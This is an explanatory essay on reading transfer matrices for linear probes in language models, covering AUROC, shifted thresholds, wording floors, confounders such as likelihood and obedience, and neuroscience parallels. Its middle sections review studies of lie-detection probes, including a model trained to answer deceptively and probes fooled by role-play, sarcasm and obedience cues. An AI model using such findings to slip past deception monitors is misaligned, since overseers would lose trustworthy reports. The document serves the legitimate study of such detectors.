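Probe A has the direction (2, 2, 0). On its own dataset, the gap is *w*·δ_A = 8 and the spread is √8, or about 2.83, so *s* = 2.83 and the AUROC is Φ(2) = 0.98. On dataset B, the gap shrinks to 4 because only the first coordinate contributes to it. The spread stays the same, so *s* = 1.41 and the AUROC is Φ(1) = 0.84. Probe B gets the same scores with the datasets swapped.

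| Source ↓ / Target → | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| **B** | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The cosine between the two directions is 0.5, and each probe keeps half of the target's best signal-to-noise ratio. The share kept equals the cosine only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Tsatsos found that distillation (retraining a model on a stronger model's outputs) rotated the direction for harmfulness by 30 to 35 degrees. The old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the cosine.

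The first coordinate could represent the likelihood of the text rather than its truth, with true statements more likely than false ones in both datasets. δ_A, δ_B and Σ would contain the same numbers, so every cell of the matrix would stay the same. The matrix can show that the two class differences share a component, but not what that component represents.

Marks and Tegmark found something close to this when they trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Some of these probes accurately classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false, in a dataset where a statement's truth and its log probability correlate at 0.95. The same probes did worse than chance on datasets where the likelier wording tends to be false. Without such datasets, the matrix would have given no reason to think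 that the model distinguishes truth from likelihood.

Good transfer throughout a larger matrix also doesn't establish that all the datasets share a component. Add a third dataset with δ_C = (0, 2, 2), in which true statements are longer and more formal but no more likely. Every pair of datasets now shares one coordinate: likelihood for A and B, length for A and C, formality for B and C. No coordinate is common to all three, yet all six transfer scores are 0.84. Now suppose a model has four coordinates and the class differences are (2, 2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2). Here all three datasets share the first coordinate, which might well be truth. The transfer matrix is identical, because with equal noise in all directions it depends only on the lengths of the class differences and the angles between them. These are the same in both models, so one set of class differences can be rotated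 onto the other. The two cases differ only in which axes carry a meaning, which doesn't affect the transfer scores.

### Rankings and thresholds

A shift in all the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin accuracy, because the threshold usually comes from the source.

Apply probe A to dataset B once more, with the threshold halfway between A's two classes. Suppose that B's texts are in a different style, and that this raises every score by *t* times the within-class spread. If half of the examples are positive,

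accuracy = ½ Φ(*s*/2 + *t*) + ½ Φ(*s*/2 − *t*).

With *s* = 1.41 and no shift, the accuracy is 76 per cent. With a shift of *t* = 3, it is 51 per cent, because the probe classifies nearly everything as true. The AUROC is 0.84 in both cases. With the shift, a matrix of accuracies would show a failure in this cell, and a reader might conclude that the model represents truth separately in A and B, even though only the zero point has moved.

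Shifts of this kind are common. In Mishra and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff for the probe's output, which is a probability, was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. For Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on colloquial text rose from 55.5 per cent at the standard cutoff of 0.5 to 64.5 per cent at the best one. They chose the best cutoff on the test data, which inflates the second figure, but the probe's ranking of the texts clearly contained information that was lost at the standard cutoff.

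In other cases the threshold explains only part of the loss. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe requests in the probe's training set. The same threshold caught 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic requests in another collection, where scores were generally lower. The AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so the ranking was worse too.

Marks and Tegmark report accuracies but avoid most of this problem by centring, which means subtracting each dataset's mean from its activations before applying a probe. This puts the threshold midway between the classes in a balanced dataset, but shifts it towards the larger class in an unbalanced one. If 90 per cent of the statements in B were true, the overall mean would be so close to the mean of the true statements that probe A would label 44 per cent of the true statements false.

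AUROC is unaffected by a shift in scores only when the shift applies to the whole target dataset. If half of B's texts, regardless of label, were in the style that raises scores by three spreads, many false statements in that style would outrank true statements in the other style, and the AUROC would fall from 0.84 to about 0.70. Pooling texts from several sources into one target dataset can therefore make transfer look worse than it is within each source. AUROC is the better measure for questions about representation, but a shifted threshold is still a failure for a probe used as a detector, because a detector has to decide when to raise an alarm.

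### How much evidence a matrix contains

The 90 transfer scores in a matrix for ten datasets come from only ten probes and ten datasets, so they are not 90 independent tests of whether the probes found one concept. All the scores in a row share the same *w*. If that direction responds to the likelihood of the text, it will score well on every target where likelihood correlates with the label. All the scores in a column share the same δ and Σ, so a target with well-separated classes tends to raise the whole column. If six of the ten datasets share a confounder, that confounder alone can produce 30 good scores.

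The two scores for a pair of datasets are also related to each other. With difference-of-means probes and noise of variance 1 in every direction,

*s*(A→B) = δ_A·δ_B / |δ_A| and *s*(B→A) = δ_A·δ_B / |δ_B|,

where |δ| is the length of the class difference. The numerators are equal, so both scores lie on the same side of 0.5, and they differ only if the signal is stronger in one dataset than in the other. The lengths themselves can be read off the diagonal, where *s* = |δ|. Anyone who knew the diagonal and the cells above it could calculate all the cells below. In a 16 × 16 matrix, 136 numbers would determine all 256. Real noise is less regular and loosens these ties, but doesn't make the cells independent.

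Economists and political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. Two pairs that include the same country may be correlated, and ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. The usual solution, described in *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015), is to treat all the pairs that include a given country as a cluster and allow the clusters to overlap. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) reanalysed six years of such studies from one journal and found that the standard errors were about half of what they should have been, although two thirds of the significant findings remained significant after correction.

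Two recent papers on language models take similar precautions. *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, whose 30 source-target pairs come from only six models, estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole sources and whole targets instead of individual pairs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares 30 × 30 matrices of how traits carry over from teacher models. It first subtracts the row and column averages to remove the effects of generally strong teachers and generally easy traits, then treats the correlation across the 900 cells as a description, not a significance test.

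For a matrix of probes, the equivalent is to resample whole datasets. With three or four datasets, the uncertainty will be very large. The evidence may be even weaker than the number of datasets implies, because they may not be independent. For example, a set of statements about cities and the set of their negations come from the same list of cities.

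## Transfer that comes from features the datasets share

Two probes can score well on each other's datasets because both learned the same confounder. Wording is the easiest confounder to check for, since a researcher can measure how accurate a classifier is from wording alone, without running the language model.

### The transfer floor

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probe scores with a floor, the score that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input. A transfer floor is the score when that classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another. For datasets of true and false statements, Garg breaks each source statement into short runs of words and characters and trains several kinds of classifier on how often these occur. Garg then picks the kind that does best on held-out source statements and applies it unchanged to the target dataset. These classifiers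 aren't pretrained, so they can learn that a statement beginning with "ninety" is usually true in one dataset, but not that Paris is in France unless the training statements mention it.

In most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, wording predicts truth poorly even within a single dataset. The floor for statements about cities is 0.46, where chance is 0.50. But for number comparisons, the floor is 0.99 for statements with "larger than" and 0.97 for statements with "smaller than", because the number words largely determine the label. A near-perfect own-dataset score on these comparisons is therefore weak evidence of what the model represents.

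Transfer scores can be more informative, because cues learned from number words don't help with sentences that have no number words. The table compares Garg's transfer floors with the accuracies of the difference-of-means probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on two sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Source | Target | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
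| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The transfers to Spanish vocabulary score well above the floor. Probes trained on number comparisons score 0.97 on translations, where the floor is 0.49, so they cover 94 per cent of the distance between the floor and a perfect score.

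The transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" is harder to interpret. The text-only classifier got every target statement wrong, because a large first number tends to make a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B probe did almost as badly, so it may have learned little more than the size of the numbers. It could instead have learned whether the first number exceeds the second, since a probe for that relation would fail in the same way. The 70B probe scored 0.55, which is far above the floor but barely above chance. It avoided the inversion, but this score doesn't show that it follows truth. When the floor is below chance, a probe also has to beat chance.

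The floor of 0.35 for negated cities has a different cause. That dataset reuses the source's city-country pairs with the labels reversed, so a classifier that has memorized the pairs gets them wrong. Garg's selected classifier had memorized some of them, while a simpler linear one had not and scored 0.47. The floor depends on the classifier, and a stronger one might find cues that Garg's missed.

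The amount of training data also affects the floor. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained word-count classifiers on conversations, about 7.5 per cent of which were toxic. A training set of 500 contained about 38 toxic examples, against about 383 in the full set, and the paper attributes the classifiers' weaker performance on the smaller set entirely to its size. A floor computed from fewer examples than the probe was trained on can therefore be misleadingly low.

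### When wording transfers too

Two datasets can share wording if the same kind of author wrote both. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model represents its user internally. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations by role-playing users with those attributes. A text-only classifier that Garg trained on the same conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98, about as well as the published probes.

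Garg then trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations alone and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, where always guessing the most common answer would give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33. There were no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Even transfer scores this high in a matrix for activation probes would not be evidence that the model had computed anything about the user.

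Garg attributes part of the drop to the style of the model that wrote the conversations. Style explains little of the gender result, because Llama-2-Chat's conversations contained fewer clues to gender than GPT-3.5's. Even a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scored only 0.77, so training on GPT-3.5's instead lowered the score very little.

We can't tell from high floors whether the model represents its user. The role-players wrote their lines to reveal the attribute, so a probe could read it from the activations whether or not the model represented it. Testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

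*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests relied on instruction phrasing and trigger words, and that they distinguished malicious from harmless text poorly once the experimenters controlled for these patterns. If two collections of harmful requests share a style of instruction, a probe trained on one may transfer to the other without detecting harm.

Activations can also contain information that isn't apparent from the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for, using three sets of labels. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all the labels right for 94 per cent of ordinary test queries, compared with 83 to 86 per cent for text-only classifiers. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe scored 60 per cent and the classifiers 36 to 39 per cent. The probe's lead grew from 8 points to 22, which is good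 evidence that it used more than surface cues. But its accuracy fell by 34 points, so it probably relied on those cues too, unless the misleading queries were also harder for other reasons.

### Confounders that a floor misses

A floor at chance rules out only the cues that the text-only classifier could learn from the source, not properties that the language model computes, such as how likely a text is. For example, a language model estimates which English word is likely to follow a Spanish one, which a text-only classifier can't learn from number comparisons.

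This weakens the first result in Garg's table. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish translations, so a probe for likelihood could score highly there while the floor stayed at 0.49. The transfer from cities to negated Spanish translations is less open to this objection. After a Spanish word and "does not mean", the 70B model tends to give the correct translation a high probability, which makes the likelier statement false. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of −0.89 between truth and log probability in these statements. A probe for likelihood alone would have scored below chance, yet theirs scored 0.96 and 0.99. Their training data probably helped. The correlation was 0.85 for the cities and −0.63 for the negated cities, so likelihood could not have predicted both sets of labels.

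The comparison is informative because truth and likelihood predict opposite labels in the target dataset. Researchers can build such a dataset for any rival property they can name and vary.

### Setting the concept against a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why a source dataset alone can't settle which label a probe has learned to predict. In a simple game, the prompt tells a model a secret bit (0 or 1), which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for an opponent. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on ally trials to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing".

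On opponent trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for one equals 1 minus its AUROC for the other. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every opponent falsely. A probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 for truth on opponent trials, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the more varied labels contributed to its higher score.

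In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally trials under different system prompts. Both classified the same held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same opponent trials, one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed this difference.

A low score on a target of this kind is easy to over-interpret. Suppose that a probe's score is

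*ac* + *br* + noise,

where *c* is 1 if the concept applies and −1 if it doesn't, *r* does the same for the rival, and the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Let the weights be *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. If the rival always agrees with the concept, the two classes lie 2(*a* + *b*) = 6 apart. If the rival is the same throughout the target, they lie 2*a* = 2 apart, and if it is always opposite, 2(*a* − *b*) = −2. The same probe then has four quite different AUROCs:

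| The rival in the target dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Always agrees with the concept | 1.00 |
| Is the same for every example | 0.92 |
| Varies independently of the concept | 0.73 |
| Is always opposite to the concept | 0.08 |

The 0.08 shows that the rival outweighs the concept in the probe's score, but the 0.92 shows that the probe still responds to the concept. A score above 0.5 on an opposed target shows only that the concept has the larger weight, and the rival may still contribute a good deal. Reporting results on a second target in which the rival stays constant would separate these cases.

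### Lie detectors and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues used opposed targets to find out what existing lie detectors track. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B factual yes-or-no questions. Each model answered each question twice, once as the default assistant and once as a character whose beliefs contradict the facts. The fifteen characters included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a British wizard. The prompts described the character without dictating any answers. After filtering and human review, 1,486 questions remained, giving 8,916 responses across the three models.

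The team then evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data, so the results can be read as part of a transfer matrix, with the earlier training sets as sources and the new tests as targets.

If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, the prompt alone reveals the label: the assistant's prompt always precedes a true answer, and a character's prompt always precedes a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three smaller datasets, each of which sets truth against one rival:

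- *Likelihood.* The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and nearly all the previous answers were false. On the next question, the false answer is more likely than the true one in every example.
- *Persona belief.* The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that her reply may agree or disagree with this view. The true answer is 42.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for a sum and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets, as "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, as "[11]". Other examples swap the two formats, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

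The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

| The probe's training data | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
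| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be truthful | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
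| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Repaired probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Six of the nine earlier versions score between 0.86 and 0.94 with the original prompts. As transfer scores, these would suggest that probes trained on very different datasets had found the same concept of lying. But two of the six fall below chance when the character's prompt comes before both answers. One of them, the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney's team, drops from 0.90 to 0.33.

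Von Klinski and colleagues checked whether the drop occurred because the true answers now followed a prompt under which the model would not have written them. They placed both answers after the default assistant's prompt, so that the false answers were out of place instead, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99. Moving answers to an unfamiliar prompt therefore does not by itself lower the probe's score. The score seems to depend on whether the prompt makes the true answer or the false one more likely and more obedient.

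The earlier versions had the most trouble with the compliance test, where all but one scored below 0.5. The exception, trained on answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.96 there but only 0.20 on the original persona responses, and it got every pair wrong when truth conflicted with persona belief.

An answer in the wrong format is presumably also unlikely, so the compliance test may partly measure likelihood. But likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on statements as chat replies scored 1.00 when likelihood conflicted with truth and 0.11 when compliance did. The low compliance score may be partly because each statement in the probe's training data followed a request to state a fact, so the false ones disobeyed the request. But the plain-text version contained no request, and the probe trained on it scored even lower, at 0.07. Von Klinski and colleagues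 suggest that the model itself links truth with compliance. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a lie is a kind of disobedience, and the model's activations may represent lying and disobedience similarly. If this is right, inspecting a dataset for suspicious correlations will not reveal every confounder.

It would also undermine the usual interpretation of good transfer between these training sets. Eight probe versions trained on quite varied data rank the correct answer below the obedient one. They might transfer well to each other because they all track truth, all track obedience, or all track a mixture of the two.

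### Repairing a probe

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on the statements in chat form plus examples in which the prompt requires a wrong answer. Such a prompt might tell the model to answer every question with "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. Here "Yes" is labelled "honest". The model gives more than 99 per cent of the probability to the obedient false answer, so in part of the training data the true answer is both unlikely and disobedient.

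The probe's score rose from 0.11 to 1.00 on the compliance test and from 0.89 to 0.98 on answers that share a character's prompt. The training data also included a new subject, chemical symbols, but leaving it out made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the format of the new examples.

The perfect scores against likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the training data set truth against both. The persona responses are a better test because the training data contained no role-play. On Llama, the probe did worst with fictional characters, scoring 0.89 for both the wizard and a citizen of the Star Trek universe when their prompts preceded both answers. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.69 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that fictional facts are entangled with real ones.

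Probes trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.03 against compliance on Llama, 0.99 on Gemma 3 and 0.36 on Gemma 4. The same training data apparently produced probes that track different properties in different models, so researchers need to repeat the tests on each model.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of 0.99 or higher, but it scored 0.17 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that further confounders remain. They may well be right, but the three known rivals could also cause the failure together. After a character's prompt, the true answer is less likely, less obedient and contrary to the character's beliefs. If truth has a weight of 3 in the probe's score and each rival has a weight of 1.5, truth outweighs any one rival but not all three combined. Datasets that set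 truth against two rivals at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

### Sarcasm, recitals and translations

Falsehoods stated without any attempt to deceive are also a useful test for probes meant to detect deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied this test to two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. One probe's training data used instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other's used role-play with a motive to lie.

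Gupta and colleagues had the model complete sentences sarcastically, play a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and recite a lie as an actor rehearsing a scene, such as a student's claim that a grandmother had needed surgery. The probes flagged between 87 and 100 per cent of these responses as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie on request. When the model played a medieval peasant with period beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96 per cent of responses and the instruction probe flagged 4 per cent.

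Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false information or talk about deception, rather than an intention to deceive. The results count strongly against intention, since nobody is trying to mislead anyone in a game of wrong answers. It is less clear which of the other properties the probes follow. The contrast between reciting a lie and translating one seems to suggest role-play, because both responses contain the same sort of lie. But in the paper's printed examples, the translation and the paraphrase include the model's comments on its own work, and the experimenters averaged the probe's score over the whole response, so the harmless comments may have lowered the average. The false-alarm rates also depend on a threshold, so a general upward shift in the scores for playful text could explain part of the result.

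Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag mistakes like the peasant's. Gupta and colleagues label the peasant's mistakes as honest because the character believes them. Von Klinski and colleagues label the same kind of mistake as a lie when their medieval physician makes it, because the default assistant knows better. Falsehood is a confounder if the goal is to detect an intention to deceive, but it is close to the target if the goal is to catch any statement that contradicts the assistant's beliefs. Researchers therefore have to define the concept before they can decide which other features count as confounders.

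### Does the list of rivals ever end?

A critic can always name another rival explanation after a probe passes the tests against the first few. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The tests by von Klinski and colleagues can't either, since a truth like 7 × 6 = 42 is also widely believed and easy to verify.

Jayabahu trained probes on ally and opponent trials together, which ruled out the prescribed answer as an explanation for their success. In these trials, the prompt stated the secret bit. Jayabahu then tested the same directions on a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one case the AUROC fell to 0.282, although a probe trained on the new version reached 1.000. Ruling out the prescribed answer had therefore not been enough to isolate truth, and the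 original direction may have followed a stored copy of the stated bit.

Still, a test usually rules out more than the explanation it was designed to exclude. If a probe ranks "(13)" above the requested "[11]", it isn't simply tracking obedience, the required format or the likelier opening bracket. No property that favours the false answer in most of the pairs can be the main explanation, even if nobody has thought of it.

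The constraints also accumulate. Whatever feature the repaired probe tracks must rank 42 above Nora's 13, the true answer above the one that earns points in the quiz, and the reality of the Moon landing above its denial when a conspiracy theorist is supposed to be speaking. Likelihood and obedience fail these requirements. Common belief meets them, but it could be tested with obscure truths and popular myths. No test of this kind can rule out a rival like "verifiable", because no labelled example can separate it from truth.

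To support a claim about two probes, each probe has to rank true answers above false ones when likelihood and obedience favour the false ones. If both do, and they transfer to each other, then neither likelihood nor obedience can be the main thing they have in common. This result supports the claim that both follow truth, or something that has agreed with truth in every test so far, more strongly than they follow likelihood or obedience.

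## How much transfer to expect, and why A to B can differ from B to A

A transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if the two probes had found exactly the same direction. An AUROC of 0.84 may be the highest possible on a target dataset with a weak signal, but well below the highest possible on one with a strong signal. Unequal signals also make transfer from A to B differ from transfer from B to A, and researchers have often read a deeper meaning into such differences.

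### Significant transfer between unrelated codes

Neuroscientists often treat transfer that is significantly above chance as evidence that two conditions share a neural code. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, tested this inference on simulated recordings in which they knew the codes were unrelated. Some of their 100 simulated neurons distinguished two classes of trial in one context, and entirely different neurons did so in the other, so the two class differences were at right angles. Ten simulated sensors each recorded a blurred sum of many neighbouring neurons, as sensors do in most brain imaging. This blurring can make two patterns look similar even if they have no neurons in common.

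This false similarity may be positive or negative in any one participant, so it can cancel out over a group. It doesn't cancel if all the participants have similar patterns, or if most neurons respond more strongly to the same class. When the simulation had neither feature, 5 per cent of experiments showed significant transfer, as expected at a 5 per cent threshold. The rate rose as either feature became stronger, and approached 100 per cent in extreme cases. Sandhaeger and Siegel also used anatomical scans of 19 people to simulate magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. When they placed two unrelated codes of realistic strength 50 millimetres apart and gave every participant the same patterns, about 70 per cent of experiments showed significant transfer.

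Real recordings raise the same concern. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* trained a classifier to tell from activity in the visual cortex where a striped pattern had appeared. The training stripes were all at one angle, and the test stripes were at other angles. The paper reports that this kind of test produces false positives, in which a representation appears not to depend on the angle when it does.

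Sensor blur has no direct counterpart in a language model. A researcher can read every number in an activation, and the model's later layers receive those same numbers. If a model packs many features into too few dimensions, the directions of unrelated features will overlap slightly, but the measurement doesn't cause that overlap. Averaging activations over a whole response, or compressing them to a few dimensions before training a probe, comes closer to blurring.

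The problem with repeated measurements applies more directly here. Researchers often compute a transfer matrix for several models and treat agreement between them as replication. But if every model reads the same texts, a confounder in those texts can shift all the scores in the same direction, as a pattern common to all participants does in the simulation.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how well a probe transfers. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, a transfer AUROC of 0.55 is almost four standard errors above chance. But if a probe trained on the target dataset scores 0.98, the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio is only 6 per cent as high.

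### What identical codes would predict

Sandhaeger and Siegel propose comparing the observed transfer with the transfer expected if the two codes were identical. They count two codes as identical if their class differences point in exactly the same direction, even if those differences vary in length.

Their measure of the information in a context is, in effect, the squared length of its class difference, after rescaling the data so that noise is equal in all directions. Simply squaring an estimated class difference would count noise as information. They therefore estimate the difference separately in two halves of the data and multiply the two estimates, so that independent noise averages out. For generalization between contexts, they multiply the class difference from one context by the class difference from the other. With noise of variance 1, the three quantities are

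information in A = |δ_A|², information in B = |δ_B|², generalization = δ_A·δ_B.

If the two differences are parallel, their product is |δ_A||δ_B|, the geometric mean of the two information values. Earlier studies often used the smaller value as the benchmark, which is too lenient when the signals are unequal. For example, if the class differences have lengths 4 and 1, the information values are 16 and 1, so identical codes should give a generalization of 4. Judged against the smaller value, a result of 1 would count as complete generalization, even though it is only a quarter of the expected 4.

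In the earlier example, the class differences (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) had one coordinate in common. Each contains 8 units of information, so identical codes would give a generalization of 8. The actual value is 2 × 2 = 4, so the transfer AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to half that generalization.

The AUROC itself gives no hint of this. The datasets' own probes score 0.98, and 0.84 is 72 per cent of the way from chance to 0.98. That percentage also changes with the strength of the signal, as we can see by multiplying both class differences by the same factor:

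| Class differences multiplied by | Own-dataset AUROC | Transfer AUROC | Share of the above-chance score kept | Share of generalization under identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.69 | 0.60 | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 72% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | nearly 100% | 50% |

In the last row, two codes that only half match look identical because both scores have reached the ceiling. Accuracy has a similar problem, which is why Sandhaeger and Siegel warn against applying their benchmark to it. Ratios of accuracies are nevertheless common. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* compares brain regions by dividing transfer accuracy by within-task accuracy, after subtracting chance. Kazei uses the same kind of ratio in finding that probes kept 81 per cent of their advantage over guessing. Such ratios can rank conditions with similar own-dataset scores,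 but they don't measure how much of the code two datasets share.

A reader with only a table of AUROCs can convert each one to a signal-to-noise ratio, as Tsatsos did, and divide the transfer value by the value for the target's own probe. If the noise is equal in all directions and the class differences are known precisely, the result is the share of generalization under identity, here 1.41/2.83 = 0.5. Under those conditions, identical codes would give the same score in every cell of a column, because each probe would do as well on the target as the target's own probe. The conversion fails for an AUROC of 1.000, which any large enough *s* could produce.

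If generalization is significantly below the benchmark, the class differences are not parallel. This conclusion holds even with sensor blur, because adding up neurons in fixed proportions can't make parallel patterns point in different directions. If generalization isn't significantly below the benchmark, the differences may be parallel, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the angle between them. Estimates of the benchmark also tend to be too low when the signal is weak, so a real shortfall can go unnoticed.

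Sandhaeger and Siegel still regard a result close to the benchmark as informative. In their simulated recordings, unrelated codes in different brain areas produced only a small fraction of the generalization expected from identical codes, though unrelated codes in the same area produced about 70 per cent of it when the signal was strong. They also analysed real recordings from 19 people who watched moving dots of high or low contrast on the left or right of a screen. Contrast generalized significantly between the two sides. Soon after the dots appeared, generalization was far below the benchmark, and Sandhaeger and Siegel think it may have been spurious. Later in the trial it came close to the benchmark, and they cautiously conclude that the underlying codes overlapped. Based on significance alone, both periods would have counted as evidence of a shared code.

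For language models, a result close to the benchmark supports the claim that the probe directions are parallel, but it doesn't show which property they track.

### One direction, two scores

Suppose that truth shifts the same coordinate in two datasets, but four times as far in A as in B:

δ_A = (4, 0, 0), δ_B = (1, 0, 0).

With noise of variance 1, difference-of-means probes trained on A and B have exactly the same direction. Transfer from A to B gives *s* = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, while transfer from B to A gives *s* = 4 and an AUROC of 0.998.

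| Source ↓ / Target → | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| **B** | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Both probes do well on A and moderately on B because the signal in B is weak. The columns show that neither probe is better, but someone comparing only the off-diagonal cells might conclude that B's probe had found a general concept and A's probe something narrower.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, found the same effect in simulated brain scans. Of the 900 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) in each scan, 392 responded to two conditions, half of them more to one condition and half more to the other. The two datasets had the same pattern and 16 trials per condition, and differed only in the amount of noise. Classifiers transferred better from the noisy dataset to the clean one than the other way round. The gap exceeded ten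 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other, and it disappeared when the ratios were equal.

They explain the gap partly by saying that a classifier trained on clean data generalizes poorly, because small changes in its boundary cause many errors on noisy data. This makes the clean-trained classifier sound worse than it is. With limited data, it should usually have the more accurate direction. Suppose that we estimate the two class differences above from 100 examples per class, using activations with 200 dimensions. Random error then adds about 4 to the squared length of each estimated difference, almost all of it at right angles to the true direction. The expected scores are roughly:

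| Source ↓ / Target → | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| **B** | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Transfer from A to B (0.74) is still lower than transfer from B to A (0.90). But A's probe sorts B better than B's own probe does (0.62), because it learned the shared direction from clearer examples. B's probe scores well below the 0.99 that A's own probe reaches on A, although the true directions are identical. A probe can therefore score lower than the target dataset's own probe because its direction was poorly estimated, and a low own-dataset score isn't a ceiling on transfer.

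Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting both scores and basing conclusions about a shared code on the better one. That is reasonable if researchers can predict which direction will do better. If they choose after seeing the results, they are more likely to get a good score by chance, because either direction could produce one.

### One signal inside another

Before these simulations, neuroscientists had sometimes explained asymmetric transfer by supposing that one condition activates only part of the code used in the other. In *Testing Simulation Theory with Cross-Modal Multivariate Classification of fMRI Data*, Etzel, Gazzola and Keysers (2008) examined whether hearing an action and performing it produce similar brain activity. Sixteen people listened to the sounds of hand and mouth actions, such as tearing paper or crunching food, and later performed hand and mouth actions themselves.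 Only about a tenth of neurons in the premotor cortex respond to such sounds, while nearly all respond when the person acts. Etzel and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on the sounds, so that it would rely on voxels that respond to both, and tested it on performed actions. They did not report results for training on performed actions and testing on sounds.

Against a chance level of 50 per cent, the classifier was right 54 per cent of the time in the left premotor cortex and 57 per cent in the right. Only these two of the ten regions passed the significance threshold, and Etzel and colleagues concluded that premotor voxels with sensory properties use a common code for hearing and acting. But the left auditory cortex missed the threshold with 55 per cent, slightly more than the left premotor cortex scored. The accuracies therefore support the contrast between regions less clearly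 than the significance tests do.

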